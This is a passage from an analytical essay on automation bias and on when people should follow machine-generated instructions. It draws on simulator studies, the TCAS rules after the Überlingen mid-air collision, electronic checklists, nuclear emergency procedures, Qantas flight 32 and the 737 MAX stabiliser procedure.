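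Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the best policy in their setting is to let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. An employer could adapt this to written instructions by asking the executor to check only the uncertain ones. Suppose the machine marks 100 of its 1,000 instructions as uncertain, and these contain 15 of the 20 errors. An executor who checks only those 100, with c at 35 per cent and f at 0.71 per cent, leaves about 15 errors in total, compared with 20 if she checks everything at the same rates. She also has 900 fewer checks to do, so she might do the remaining 100 better.

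The arrangement depends on the machine signalling uncertainty when it is likely to be wrong. If a drifted meter leads a program to close valve 12, the program would signal none, because the readings fit its rules perfectly. The technician would then get no prompt to check the thermometer, even though checking would have helped.

### Two people and one machine

One remedy is to have a second person check too. If each person misses 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, and their misses are independent, about 42 per cent (0.65 × 0.65) get past both. Of the 20 wrong instructions in the example, 8 or 9 would get through, compared with 13 for one person.

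Independence is a strong assumption. If p is the share of errors each person misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share both miss is p² + ρp(1 − p). With a correlation of 0.5, about 11 of the 20 errors get through. With a correlation of 1, the second person catches nothing that the first missed, so 13 get through, the same as with one person.

Two people who never speak to each other can still miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone. By the catch rates that Beck and colleagues measured, one person misses 18 per cent of misspelt figures and 69 per cent of figures that break a definition rule, or 43.5 per cent of an equal mixture. Squaring the rate for each type gives the share that two people would both miss: 3 per cent of the misspelt figures and 48 per cent of the rule-breaking ones, or about 25 per cent overall. Most of these remaining errors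 are rule-breaking figures, the kind of error that neither person understands. Squaring the 43.5 per cent average instead gives 19 per cent, which is too low because it ignores the difference between the two types.

Checkers who see the same machine output may also be biased in the same direction. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, sometimes with AI recommendations that favoured one race. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and the participants' choices tended to follow the AI's bias. A colleague who reviewed those choices with the same recommendations would probably have raised few objections.

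For the same reason, agreement between checkers can be misleading. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people working from machine suggestions made more systematic errors than people working without them, whose errors were more random. They warn that studies that judge quality by how often reviewers agree may overestimate it when the same suggestions influenced all the reviewers. A second person's approval of a procedure may therefore add little if both people read the machine's answer first.

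People tend to work less hard in a group, which could also weaken a second check. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people had to spot brief flashes on a computer screen. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. But an audience can make people work harder, so it wasn't obvious beforehand what effect a second crew member would have in a cockpit.

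Skitka's Study 2 tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They did the same simulated flying as in Study 1, with an aid that missed six events and gave six wrong directives. In each pair, the pilot tracked the target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped monitor the instruments while doing two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Skitka told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

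On average, crews carried out 3.25 of the six wrong directives and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events. A second person did not significantly change either number. If one person follows 3.25 wrong directives, two independent checkers should let through only about 1.8. With 48 crews of each size and the spread of scores that Skitka reports, she would probably have detected a drop that large, although she could easily have missed a drop of half a directive.

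However, the co-pilots weren't full checkers, because they also had sums to do and the pilot could press a button without their agreement. Requiring two people to reach a diagnosis separately, or to press a button each, might work better, but Study 2 tested neither. Skitka mentions a parallel simulator study at NASA Ames in which two-person crews of real pilots also showed automation bias, but that study didn't compare them with pilots working alone.

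### A warning on the screen and a warning beforehand

Skitka tried two simpler remedies in the same experiment. One was to show half of the crews the word "Verify" with every directive, which had no significant effect on errors of either kind. Perhaps this isn't surprising, since a word that appears every time doesn't show which directive is wrong.

She also varied the training. Some crews learned that they could check directives against the gauges and the map, and others learned that they had to. A third group learned that they had to check, that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, and what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them.

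| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | Catch rate | Errors that get through, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 | 36% | 13 |
| Must check | 3.31 | 45% | 11 |
| Must check, with an explanation of the errors | 2.59 | 57% | 9 |

The difference between the "could check" and "must check" groups was not statistically significant, but crews who learned about the errors followed fewer wrong directives than either group. Their improvement over the "could check" group was about as large as an independent second checker should provide, and it took only a short explanation.

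The training had no effect on omission errors. One possible reason is that people can remember the warning when a directive arrives but have no such cue when the aid doesn't announce an event. People who carry out machine-generated procedures mostly face the easier case, since a message always arrives before they act.

These students flew soon after their training, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would last for months. Skitka also doesn't separately report how many correct directives the trained crews refused. If the explanation made the crews suspicious of the aid in general, some of the gain could disappear in a workplace where the machine is wrong only 2 per cent of the time.

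### Whether accountability makes people check

Skitka's correlations suggest that people follow wrong instructions partly because they feel that the machine has taken over the responsibility. If so, making them answer for their decisions might help. Psychologists usually create this accountability by telling participants that they will have to explain what they did.

The experiments with students are fairly encouraging. Wilkins's master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (2019), reviews two experiments on people monitoring automated systems (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000; Shah and Bliss, 2017) and reports that accountability reduced both omission and commission errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also found less automation bias in a simulated cockpit among people who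 saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance.

The result was different with professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report that making some pilots accountable in the simulator study with the false engine fire had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other cues and less likely to make errors.

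Perhaps the pilots already felt as accountable as they were going to. A student in a laboratory has little reason to care about a simulated aircraft until told they will be questioned afterwards, but an airline pilot has spent years in a job where mistakes can kill people and end careers. If so, telling technicians that they will be held accountable may have a large effect on those who had never thought about it and almost none on experienced staff.

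The link between felt accountability and checking is harder to interpret, because the researchers found it after the event and did not assign pilots to feel accountable or not. Careful people may both feel accountable and check more, or pilots who remembered checking may have described themselves as accountable because of it. The result from Burdick and colleagues also concerns how people saw themselves, so it may have the same weakness. An employer therefore can't assume that telling technicians they are responsible will make them careful.

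Wilkins also points out that in the earlier experiments the researcher was present as an authority figure, and people tend to comply with authority. In the thesis's own experiment, 40 people played a cooperative game with a computer-controlled partner, with no authority figure present. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared and in their scores, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The game did not test whether people caught a machine's mistakes, so it shows only that expecting an interview can change how people work with a machine.

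The timing of accountability may also matter. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability generally helped most when people knew about it before they decided and did not know who their audience would be. An inquiry that begins after somebody has been burned is too late to affect that day's check, though it may affect other technicians who hear about it. If they hear only of colleagues who got into trouble for following the machine's instructions, their safest course may be to refuse instructions more often, including correct ones.

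Money is another way to motivate people, but it did not improve the accuracy of participants who checked greenhouse gas figures. Beck and colleagues offered half of them a bonus of 75 pence, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished among the most accurate tenth. The result counts somewhat against the suggestion in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that much automation bias comes from people who have no incentive to check. The survey's view has some support, because three studies that gave experts a realistic version of their own work found much weaker bias than the others. But experts differ from online workers in what they know as well as in what they stand to lose.

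The bonus may have been too small, or too unlikely, to matter. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already doing their best and that the task was hard. Someone who doesn't understand a definition rule won't catch a breach of it by caring more, and fear of the inquiry does little to help a technician who can't tell a normal reactor temperature from a dangerous one. Marking the highest safe temperature on the thermometer would probably help her more.

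## Instructions pilots must obey: collision avoidance

People carrying out instructions they have no way to check will catch very few wrong ones, so a regulator may do best to forbid them to refuse. Aviation regulators, for example, require pilots to follow a computer's instruction in the last half-minute before a possible mid-air collision, even if an air traffic controller has just told them to do the opposite.

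The computer is part of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The United States has required it on airliners with more than 30 seats since the end of 1993, and European countries began to require it in 2000.

### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that replies when it receives a certain signal. TCAS sends that signal to nearby aircraft and needs no equipment on the ground. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), explains that the TCAS computer calculates another aircraft's distance from how long its reply takes, and finds its direction using a directional antenna. The reply also contains the aircraft's altitude.

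The computer uses successive replies to estimate how long the two aircraft have until they are closest, and updates the estimate every second. This is roughly the distance between them divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. If the aircraft are going to pass too close vertically, the computer issues a traffic advisory, a spoken "traffic, traffic", which warns the pilots to look for the other aircraft. At high altitude, this comes 48 seconds before the closest point. At 35 seconds, the computer issues a resolution advisory, which orders a manoeuvre such as "climb, climb". A green band on the vertical speed dial shows how fast to climb or descend.

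The manoeuvres are always vertical. If both aircraft have TCAS, each unit transmits the direction it has chosen, and the other must choose the opposite one. If both choose the same direction at the same time, the unit with the higher identification number switches. The pilots then have five seconds to start climbing or descending, normally at 1,500 feet per minute.

Suppose two aircraft are at the same height and both pilots take the full five seconds to respond. Ignoring the time needed to pick up vertical speed, each aircraft moves 750 feet in the remaining 30 seconds, so they pass 1,500 feet apart. If one pilot ignores the advisory and stays level, they still pass 750 feet apart. But if one pilot does the opposite of what the advisory orders, both aircraft move 750 feet in the same direction and collide, even if the other pilot follows the advisory perfectly.

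### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. Their paths crossed at right angles. An air traffic control centre in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft.

One controller was handling all of the centre's airspace because his colleague was resting. Technicians were working on the radar system, which left him without the visual warning that normally marks converging aircraft. They had also disconnected the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their screens and tried to phone him eleven times. He was guiding a delayed Airbus from a second workstation, on a different radio frequency.

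The table follows the times in the BFU report.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews get a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller doesn't hear |
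| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people die |

The Boeing's captain, alone at the controls while his copilot was in the lavatory, began to descend about two seconds after the advisory.

The Tupolev was already starting to descend when its advisory came. A copilot with no official duties on that flight said, "It says climb." The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down," and the copilot asked, "Descend?" The controller, who knew of neither advisory, then repeated his order to descend, and the discussion stopped. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

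Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, found in a simulation that the first pair of advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. The Boeing descended about 1,100 feet before the collision, so the Tupolev would probably have passed well above it even if its crew had ignored both orders and stayed level. Unlike Skitka's students, who followed a machine against better evidence, the Tupolev crew followed a person's wrong instruction over a machine's correct one.

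TCAS can reverse its orders if a crew goes the wrong way. But the version in use in 2002 could do so only if the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and these two were descending at almost the same height. Eurocontrol found that a modification that already existed would have produced a reversal in time to prevent the collision, provided that the Boeing's crew obeyed that order too. Version 7.1, whose technical standard dates from 2008, improved the reversal logic.

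### What the rules said, and what changed

The rules in 2002 were unclear about which order the Tupolev's crew should follow. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets worldwide aviation rules, let pilots use their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. Another ICAO document stated that pilots must avoid manoeuvring against an advisory, but it contained mainly technical specifications. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. Readers could take this to mean that the controller came first, although the guide also instructed pilots to follow advisories that conflicted with a controller's clearance.

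The Tupolev's flight manual had the same problem. It ranked obeying controllers among the most important ways to avoid a collision and listed the response to a climb advisory under "Recommendation to the crew". Yet it also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an advisory.

The crew had learned about TCAS in a classroom and a parked aircraft, not in a simulator. The BFU suggests that the instructor may not have known that the other aircraft normally gets the opposite advisory, the fact that made descending so dangerous. The report lists the descent as an immediate cause of the accident but accepts that the decision could seem correct from his point of view.

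In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow advisories whatever a controller says. According to Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023), ICAO and national authorities decided that TCAS orders take precedence over controllers' instructions. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss regulator FOCA, says pilots must obey immediately, even if the message contradicts air traffic control. OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for people in flight operations, explains that there is an exception for greater dangers, such as hitting the ground or stalling.

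### The trial

Swiss prosecutors charged eight employees of Skyguide, the company that ran the Zurich centre. The controller on duty never stood trial, because a man who lost his family in the crash had killed him in 2004.

In September 2007 a court in Bülach, near Zurich, convicted four of the eight of negligent homicide. Swissinfo's *Four Skyguide employees found guilty* reports that three received suspended 12-month prison sentences and the fourth was fined 13,500 Swiss francs. The three were managers, and the fourth had been in charge of the maintenance work, according to DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007). The court acquitted the other four, including the controller who had been on his break, according to The Independent.

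The judge said that staffing the whole centre with one controller at night went "completely against air traffic security principles", according to Reuters' *Swiss convict 4 air controllers over 2002 jet crash* (2007). The managers had blamed the controllers' conduct. The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* quotes the judge as replying that none of the accused could excuse themselves by pointing to another person who could have prevented the disaster.

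That seems right. Either the controller or the Tupolev's instructor could have prevented the collision that night, but the managers had tolerated single-controller nights for years and had far more time to think about the danger. Since all the defendants worked for Skyguide, the verdict did not settle how much blame belonged to the people who wrote the contradictory rules and manuals.

### How often pilots comply

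Clearer rules have not made pilots reliably obey TCAS. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Eurocontrol researchers Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) analysed a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. Aircraft can transmit a message when TCAS issues a resolution advisory, so the researchers could compare 1,176 advisories with what the aircraft did next.

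Drozdowski and Michalski report in *What's going on up there?* that pilots followed only 38 per cent of the advisories, and that in 58 per cent of cases they either did not follow them or flew the opposite way. The controllers' federation IFATCA says pilots flew the opposite way in 34 per cent of cases.

These figures probably understate how well pilots comply. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when the pilot gets an advisory to climb. If the pilot reacts after the permitted five seconds and pulls up at the recommended quarter of a g, the aircraft needs about six more seconds to reach the required climb. Eight seconds after the advisory, when the researchers first scored the response, the aircraft is still sinking slightly even though the pilot has responded correctly.

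Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second scoring method, which allows for the aircraft's initial vertical speed, the pilot's reaction time and limits on acceleration. Measured compliance depended on the scoring method and was markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory than at 8 seconds. Even then, pilots flew almost a third of the advisories incorrectly. Airline pilots generally did better than those flying cargo, business or military aircraft.

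Obeying did help. Correct responses increased the vertical distance at which the aircraft passed each other, and incorrect ones reduced it.

The radar study did not investigate why pilots departed from advisories. OPSGROUP thinks they do so mainly because they believe they can see the other aircraft. But the aircraft they see may not be the one that triggered the advisory, and people judge relative height badly at altitude. The Tupolev's crew could see the Boeing, but they could not have judged its height reliably on a dark night. Other pilots are startled, have a contrary order from a controller, or worry that a heavy aircraft near its maximum altitude can't climb. In that last case, OPSGROUP advises climbing weakly or staying level, since either is much safer than descending.

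Lack of recent training explains only a few cases. In *TCAS RA Survey*, about 5 per cent of pilots involved in such events reported no TCAS training in the previous five years. The content of the training may matter more, because it included the less common advisories, such as those that make one aircraft cross the other's altitude, only around 30 per cent of the time.

Some pilots appeared to disobey because an advisory was badly worded. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, but *TCAS II version 7.1* describes many cases in which pilots did the opposite. The new version replaced the wording with "level off, level off". Requiring pilots to obey could not have solved this problem, because these pilots may well have thought they were obeying.

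### What pilots give up and what they need in return

A pilot who follows an advisory gives up most of the choice about where the aircraft goes for perhaps half a minute. The pilot relies instead on the earlier judgement of the people who designed and tested the logic, certified the equipment and corrected faults that monitoring revealed. Following the advisory makes sense if their judgement is better than the pilot's would be in those seconds.

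Pilots are usually right to obey TCAS because they know so little themselves. The BFU accepts that the final decision belongs to the pilot in principle, but argues that the pilot has no better basis for it than TCAS can provide. Obeying also makes pilots predictable. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road will pass safely if both keep right, but if one goes left, both are in danger. Pilots likewise need to know that the other crew will follow its TCAS instructions.

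In 84 per cent of the encounters that Michalski and Drozdowski recorded, only one aircraft received an advisory, so the argument about predictability was weaker in those cases. But a pilot can't tell from the cockpit whether the other aircraft has an advisory too, so a rule that applied only when both aircraft had advisories would be useless.

Whether the bargain is fair to pilots depends partly on how narrow the task is. TCAS orders only vertical manoeuvres, orders no climbs or descents very close to the ground, and announces "clear of conflict" when the danger has passed. Most advisories change an aircraft's height by less than 500 feet, according to OPSGROUP. Engineers can simulate a great many such encounters, but they could not test a system nearly as thoroughly if it wrote a new repair procedure for every fault. Users of that system would therefore have much less reason to give up their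 judgement.

Pilots, or regulators acting for them, also need to know how often the system is wrong. Compliance figures don't measure this, because a pilot who obeys an advisory that brings two aircraft closer together would still count as compliant. Eurocontrol found the problems with reversals and with "adjust vertical speed" by monitoring TCAS in service, after authorities had already required airlines to use it. Reliability also depends on whether the equipment is working. At the time of the Überlingen accident, an airliner carried only one TCAS unit and could keep flying for up to ten days if that unit failed. Michalski and Drozdowski found that some aircraft still flew each day with TCAS out of service, or in a mode that gave traffic advisories but never ordered a manoeuvre.

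Pilots also need protection when they comply with an advisory. US guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation warns that crews may respond late because they are reluctant to depart from a controller's clearance or fear official scrutiny. Under the same guidance, a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation". It would be unfair to hold pilots responsible for refusing an advisory and also blame them for obeying one that turns out to be wrong.

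The ICAO rules of 2002 dealt with only part of this. Once an aircraft left its clearance to follow an advisory, the controller was no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. But the rules also stated that TCAS did not change the responsibilities of pilots and controllers. These two provisions did not settle who would be responsible for the result if a crew obeyed a faulty advisory.

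### Giving the manoeuvre to the autopilot

If pilots should add no judgement of their own, it is hard to see why they should have to move the controls. Pilots who only carry out an instruction can delay, misread or reverse it, but can't improve it. *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, from the European air traffic research programme SESAR, similarly argues that the autopilot should fly the manoeuvre, because pilots' responses often differ from the responses TCAS is designed for.

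Airbus already offers an automatic response to these advisories. If the autopilot is on when an advisory comes, it flies the climb or descent while the crew watches. In a SESAR trial, the automatic response cut the delay to no more than four seconds. According to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, the function is on all A350s and A380s and on newly built A320-family aircraft and A330s. In September 2021, however, only about a third of the A320-family aircraft and A330s in service had it.

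The pilot then supervises the manoeuvre instead of flying it. The aircraft avoids the collision even if nobody does anything, so a startled pilot no longer endangers it, but one who has decided to disobey still does. In the same second that TCAS ordered the climb, the Tupolev's crew switched off the part of the autopilot that controls climbing and descending. Botargues explains in *Airbus AP/FD TCAS mode* that when an Airbus's autopilot is off, guidance bars on the display show the pilot how to fly the manoeuvre, but the instructor could have ignored those too.

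Pilots have good reason to want to keep the power to intervene, because designers can't foresee every failure. TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and a crew might see one directly in the path of an automatic climb. A crew might also notice damage to their own aircraft that makes the manoeuvre dangerous. The captain's emergency authority exists for such cases. IFALPA's *Automatic airborne collision avoidance systems (Auto ACAS)*, a statement by the international pilots' federation, requires that pilots be able to fly the manoeuvre by hand.

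This defence works best for problems that are visible from the cockpit. If another aircraft's transponder reports the wrong altitude, the display gives no sign of the error, and the pilot has only a few seconds to suspect one. Designers also cannot assume that a crew will successfully take over from faulty automation, as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed.

Still, the risk of unforeseen failures is a stronger argument for letting pilots take over than for making them fly every avoidance manoeuvre by hand. Airbus lets crews take over at any time, and its analysis of more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights found that they left the autopilot on in 91 per cent of resolution advisories. The other 9 per cent would be worth studying closely because they would include any cases in which a pilot rescued the aircraft from a bad manoeuvre or spoiled a good one.

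## Checklists and control-room procedures

A collision advisory calls for one kind of manoeuvre and is usually over within a minute. If an aircraft loses its hydraulics or a reactor loses its cooling water, the crew may have to carry out dozens of steps, and the faults can combine in ways that nobody has simulated. Crews have long used written procedures for such emergencies. In many cockpits and some control rooms, a computer now selects the procedure to display and tracks the steps, although people still write every step in advance.

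### How an electronic checklist works

*Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001) describes the electronic checklist system on the Boeing 777. When sensors detect a fault, such as a loss of hydraulic pressure, a message appears and the computer puts the matching checklist in a queue, so the pilots don't have to find the right page in a handbook. A box on the screen shows the current step. If the step involves a switch whose position the computer can sense, the line turns green only when the switch is set correctly. The pilots check off the other steps themselves.

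Where a checklist branches, the box moves to the next step on the correct branch, and the other branch changes colour. The computer saves any steps that belong later in the flight and adds them to the approach or landing checklist. When one failure causes several others, their checklists may conflict, so the computer gathers the correct steps into one list and holds back the rest.

Boorman lists 15 errors that crews make with paper checklists, such as skipping a step, losing their place after an interruption or picking the wrong checklist for a fault. The Boeing 777's electronic checklist prevents or reduces 14 of them. In Detroit in 1987, for example, the crew of an MD-80 missed the taxi checklist, which included setting the flaps, and went on to the next one. The take-off warning system also failed, and 156 people died. An electronic checklist would have shown the taxi list first, with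 the flaps item incomplete. The remaining error is omitting every checklist for a critical phase of flight, which the 777's system shows only when someone next opens it.

Two Boeing employees estimated how many of 81 accidents from late 1978 to 2001 an electronic checklist might have prevented. For each accident, they multiplied their estimates of two probabilities: that a checklist error had occurred, and that an electronic checklist would then have prevented the accident. An accident with probabilities of 60 and 50 per cent would count as 0.3 of an accident prevented. The total for the 777's system was 15.2 accidents. For a simpler version that could neither sense switches nor select checklists from fault messages, the total was 8.3.

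The analysts chose the 81 accidents because they suspected checklist errors in them, so the system would prevent far fewer than a fifth of all accidents. Boorman acknowledges that the analysts, an instructor and a designer who worked on the system, were not impartial. The calculation also leaves out any accidents an electronic checklist might cause. Nearly half of the estimated benefit comes from letting the computer sense switches and select checklists, and a crew that relies on it for both has less reason to look at the aircraft's instruments.

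### Twelve crews and two damaged engines

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center tested this concern in a simulator in 1990, several years before the 777 flew. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) compared paper checklists with two electronic designs. In the manual design, the pilot touched each item on the screen, and the computer then checked whether the crew had done it. In the automatic design, the computer scanned the whole list as soon as it opened and marked the completed items without waiting for the pilot. The computer could sense about 70 per cent of the items, so the pilot dealt only with the others and any that remained incomplete.

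*Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications* (Segal, 1994) describes the last flight in a study of twelve two-pilot crews from the same airline, four using each type of checklist. Just after take-off from San Francisco, birds damaged both engines. A fire warning came on for nine seconds, but no other instrument indicated a fire. The right engine was in much worse condition and produced very little thrust, so a crew that shut down the left engine would have to depend on the right.

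One of the four paper crews and five of the eight electronic crews shut down the left engine. The other six crews kept both engines running. Aviation Today reports that 25 per cent of crews using paper and 75 per cent of those using automatic sensing made the error, in what appears to be the same experiment. If so, three automatic crews and two manual crews made it. The last column of the table gives ratings from an experienced pilot who watched from inside the cockpit.

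| Checklist | Crews | Shut down the left engine | Communication and decisions, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 4 | 1 | 3.88 |
| Manual | 4 | 2 (inferred) | 3.83 |
| Automatic | 4 | 3 (inferred) | 4.3 |

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) concludes that more automatic checklists discourage crews from gathering information. A crew may come to rely on what the checklist shows about the aircraft instead of checking the aircraft's own systems. The paper says the same of asking crews to perform steps from memory, so the problem isn't limited to computers. Segal adds that the crews who left both engines running discussed more information about the aircraft's condition.

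With only twelve crews, though, the difference could easily be chance. If the type of checklist had no effect and six crews were going to shut down the left engine anyway, the probability that no more than one of them was using a paper checklist would be 27 per cent.

Segal also questions whether the shutdown is a good measure of performance. All twelve crews landed safely, and returning quickly is a sensible response to damaged engines. Five of the six fastest crews had electronic checklists. The cockpit observer rated the automatic crews highest overall, perhaps because they worked together smoothly. But shutting down the better engine just after take-off is unsafe, even if the crew returns smoothly. An electronic checklist can make sure a crew completes every step of an engine shutdown even when they have chosen the wrong engine.

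### When the written steps don't fit

Nuclear operators depend even more heavily on written procedures. When a reactor shuts down in an emergency, the crew in effect runs a program by hand, working through a book that specifies which readings to check, what they mean, what to do and which procedure to open next.

In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) tested whether reading and following the steps is enough to handle an emergency. They analysed 38 simulator runs by crews from two US plants. The scenarios included faults that the procedures did not fully cover.

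In one scenario, high-pressure reactor coolant leaked into a low-pressure system used to remove heat from the reactor, and from there into another cooling system. Crews could reach the procedure for this kind of leak only from a step for checking radiation in a neighbouring building. In most runs the radiation appeared after the crew had passed that step, and the rules gave them no reason to go back. Eight of the nine crews therefore had no written route to the procedure they needed.

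All nine crews still found that something was wrong in the heat-removal system. Five had suspected early that this was not an ordinary leak, because the reactor's containment building showed fewer signs of one than they expected. Crews consulted plant diagrams, and three used the leak procedure even though its entry condition had not been met. Seven crews decided to isolate the affected part of the heat-removal system, five of them on their own judgement. These crews succeeded because they could compare the procedure with what they expected of the plant.

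Another scenario required crews to skip steps. They had just restored the water supply that carried heat away from the reactor when the procedures sent them back to a list whose steps would have cut it off again. Most crews recognised this and skipped those steps. The background document for the procedures said operators might need to use their judgement here. But two crews also had a leaking valve, and at first they mistook its effects for normal cooling and departed from the procedure by deciding not to start a safety system.

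In a third scenario, a note allowed crews to start the safety system early if conditions "degraded". Most did not realise they had this choice and waited for a reading that explicitly required action. In practice, crews had little discretion if they overlooked the note or were unsure when it applied.

Roth and colleagues chose difficult cases, so their results don't show how often emergency procedures fail. The operators also knew they were in a training exercise, so they could expect something unusual. Even so, in each scenario roughly one crew in ten had trouble finding the source of the problem and responding to it.

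*Evaluation of the Computerized Procedures Manual II (COPMA II)* (Converse, 1995) compared paper and computerised procedures using eight pairs of licensed operators at a scaled-down reactor facility. In simulated accidents, the operators made half as many errors with the computerised procedures, though they took longer to start one. This is good evidence that software helps people carry out suitable steps, but it doesn't show how they would manage if the software caused them to miss the procedure they needed.

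Later systems vary in how much of the work they take over. A 2011 engineering guide from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers sorts computerised procedures into three types. The simplest displays the text, a more advanced type also shows plant data and evaluates the conditions in each step, and the most advanced can also send commands to the equipment. With the most advanced type, operators partly shift from carrying out steps to approving or supervising them.

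### The double bind

Crews who skip an unsuitable step may be praised for their judgement or blamed for ignoring the rules, depending on what happens next. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, describes this as a double bind, an idea he credits to Woods and Shattuck. When harm results, people can be blamed for being inflexible if they followed a procedure that didn't fit, or for breaking the rules if they departed from it without full knowledge of the situation.

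Dekker's main example is a Swissair jet that caught fire near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998. The co-pilot suggested descending quickly and dumping fuel early so that the aircraft would be light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast and insisted on working through the smoke and fire checklists. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 229 people aboard.

Canada's Transportation Safety Board calculated that, even if the crew had headed for Halifax at the first smell of smoke, the fire would have made a safe landing impossible before they got there. The captain may still have set the wrong priorities by not listening to the co-pilot, but blaming him for the deaths assumes that following the co-pilot's advice would have saved people. Dekker also stresses how uncertain the crew were about the damage and the time they had left.

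Dekker argues that threatening to punish people for departing from procedures makes the problem worse, because they then want more evidence before they adapt a procedure and may not have time to gather it. In the earlier arithmetic, stricter enforcement means people refuse fewer correct steps, but it also lowers the catch rate. That can be a good trade if the procedure nearly always fits, but a very bad one in something like the leak scenario.

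A worker blamed for following a procedure can point to a document that an employer approved, which is easier than defending a hurried judgement to depart from it. Workers who mainly want to avoid trouble will therefore tend to follow the steps, even when departing from them looks somewhat safer for everybody else.

Dekker recommends that organisations find out why people depart from procedures and train them to judge when to do so. He admits that nobody is sure how best to teach this.

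### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an engine burst on a Qantas Airbus A380 carrying 469 people shortly after take-off from Singapore, and the fragments damaged the wing, fuel system and wiring. The aircraft's Electronic Centralised Aircraft Monitor (ECAM), Airbus's counterpart to Boeing's electronic checklist, displays faults and the steps for dealing with them. It showed so many messages that the crew needed about 50 minutes to complete the initial procedures.

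The crew followed most of these steps but not all. One ECAM step was to transfer fuel to correct an imbalance between the tanks. One of the pilots had seen from the cabin that fuel was leaking from the left wing, and the crew decided not to transfer any more because they weren't sure the fuel system was intact. Later, the program for calculating landing distance gave no answer. The crew removed the settings for a wet runway, since the controllers had told them it was dry, and the program then calculated that they could stop with 100 metres to spare. They landed safely, and nobody was hurt.

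This is a good example of the skill Dekker wants people to have, but the crew had unusual advantages. The cockpit had five pilots, the aircraft remained controllable, and somebody could look at the wing. A technician who has two minutes and can't see the reactor's temperature has much less to work with.

Because the flight ended well, it can't show whether people would have blamed the crew for departing from the steps. The 50 minutes the crew spent on procedures do support Dekker's point. Many people admired the crew's patience, but if the wing had caught fire during that time, some of them would probably have asked why the pilots had not landed sooner, as people did about the Swissair captain.

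*A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks*, by Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues, proposes a design in which automation handles the checklist, partly because pilots still make errors with current systems. Automation could have saved the Qantas crew a lot of work, but it could also have pumped fuel towards a leak unless its sensors detected the damage or the crew stopped it in time.

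### The stabiliser procedure on the 737 MAX

People disagree about whether the pilots in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes had a procedure that fitted the situation. The Lion Air crash in October 2018 killed 189 people, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019 killed 157. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues attribute both crashes to the crews' inability to overcome the effects of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had added MCAS to make the aircraft feel and pitch like an older 737. MCAS lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the adjustable horizontal surface at the tail. In each accident, false readings from one sensor triggered it repeatedly.

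Boeing had assumed that pilots would treat such a fault as a runaway stabiliser, for which they had memorised a procedure. The procedure included turning off two switches to cut power to the stabiliser's motor, after which a pilot could move the stabiliser by turning a wheel in the cockpit. No computer selected this procedure, so the pilots had to recognise the condition themselves.

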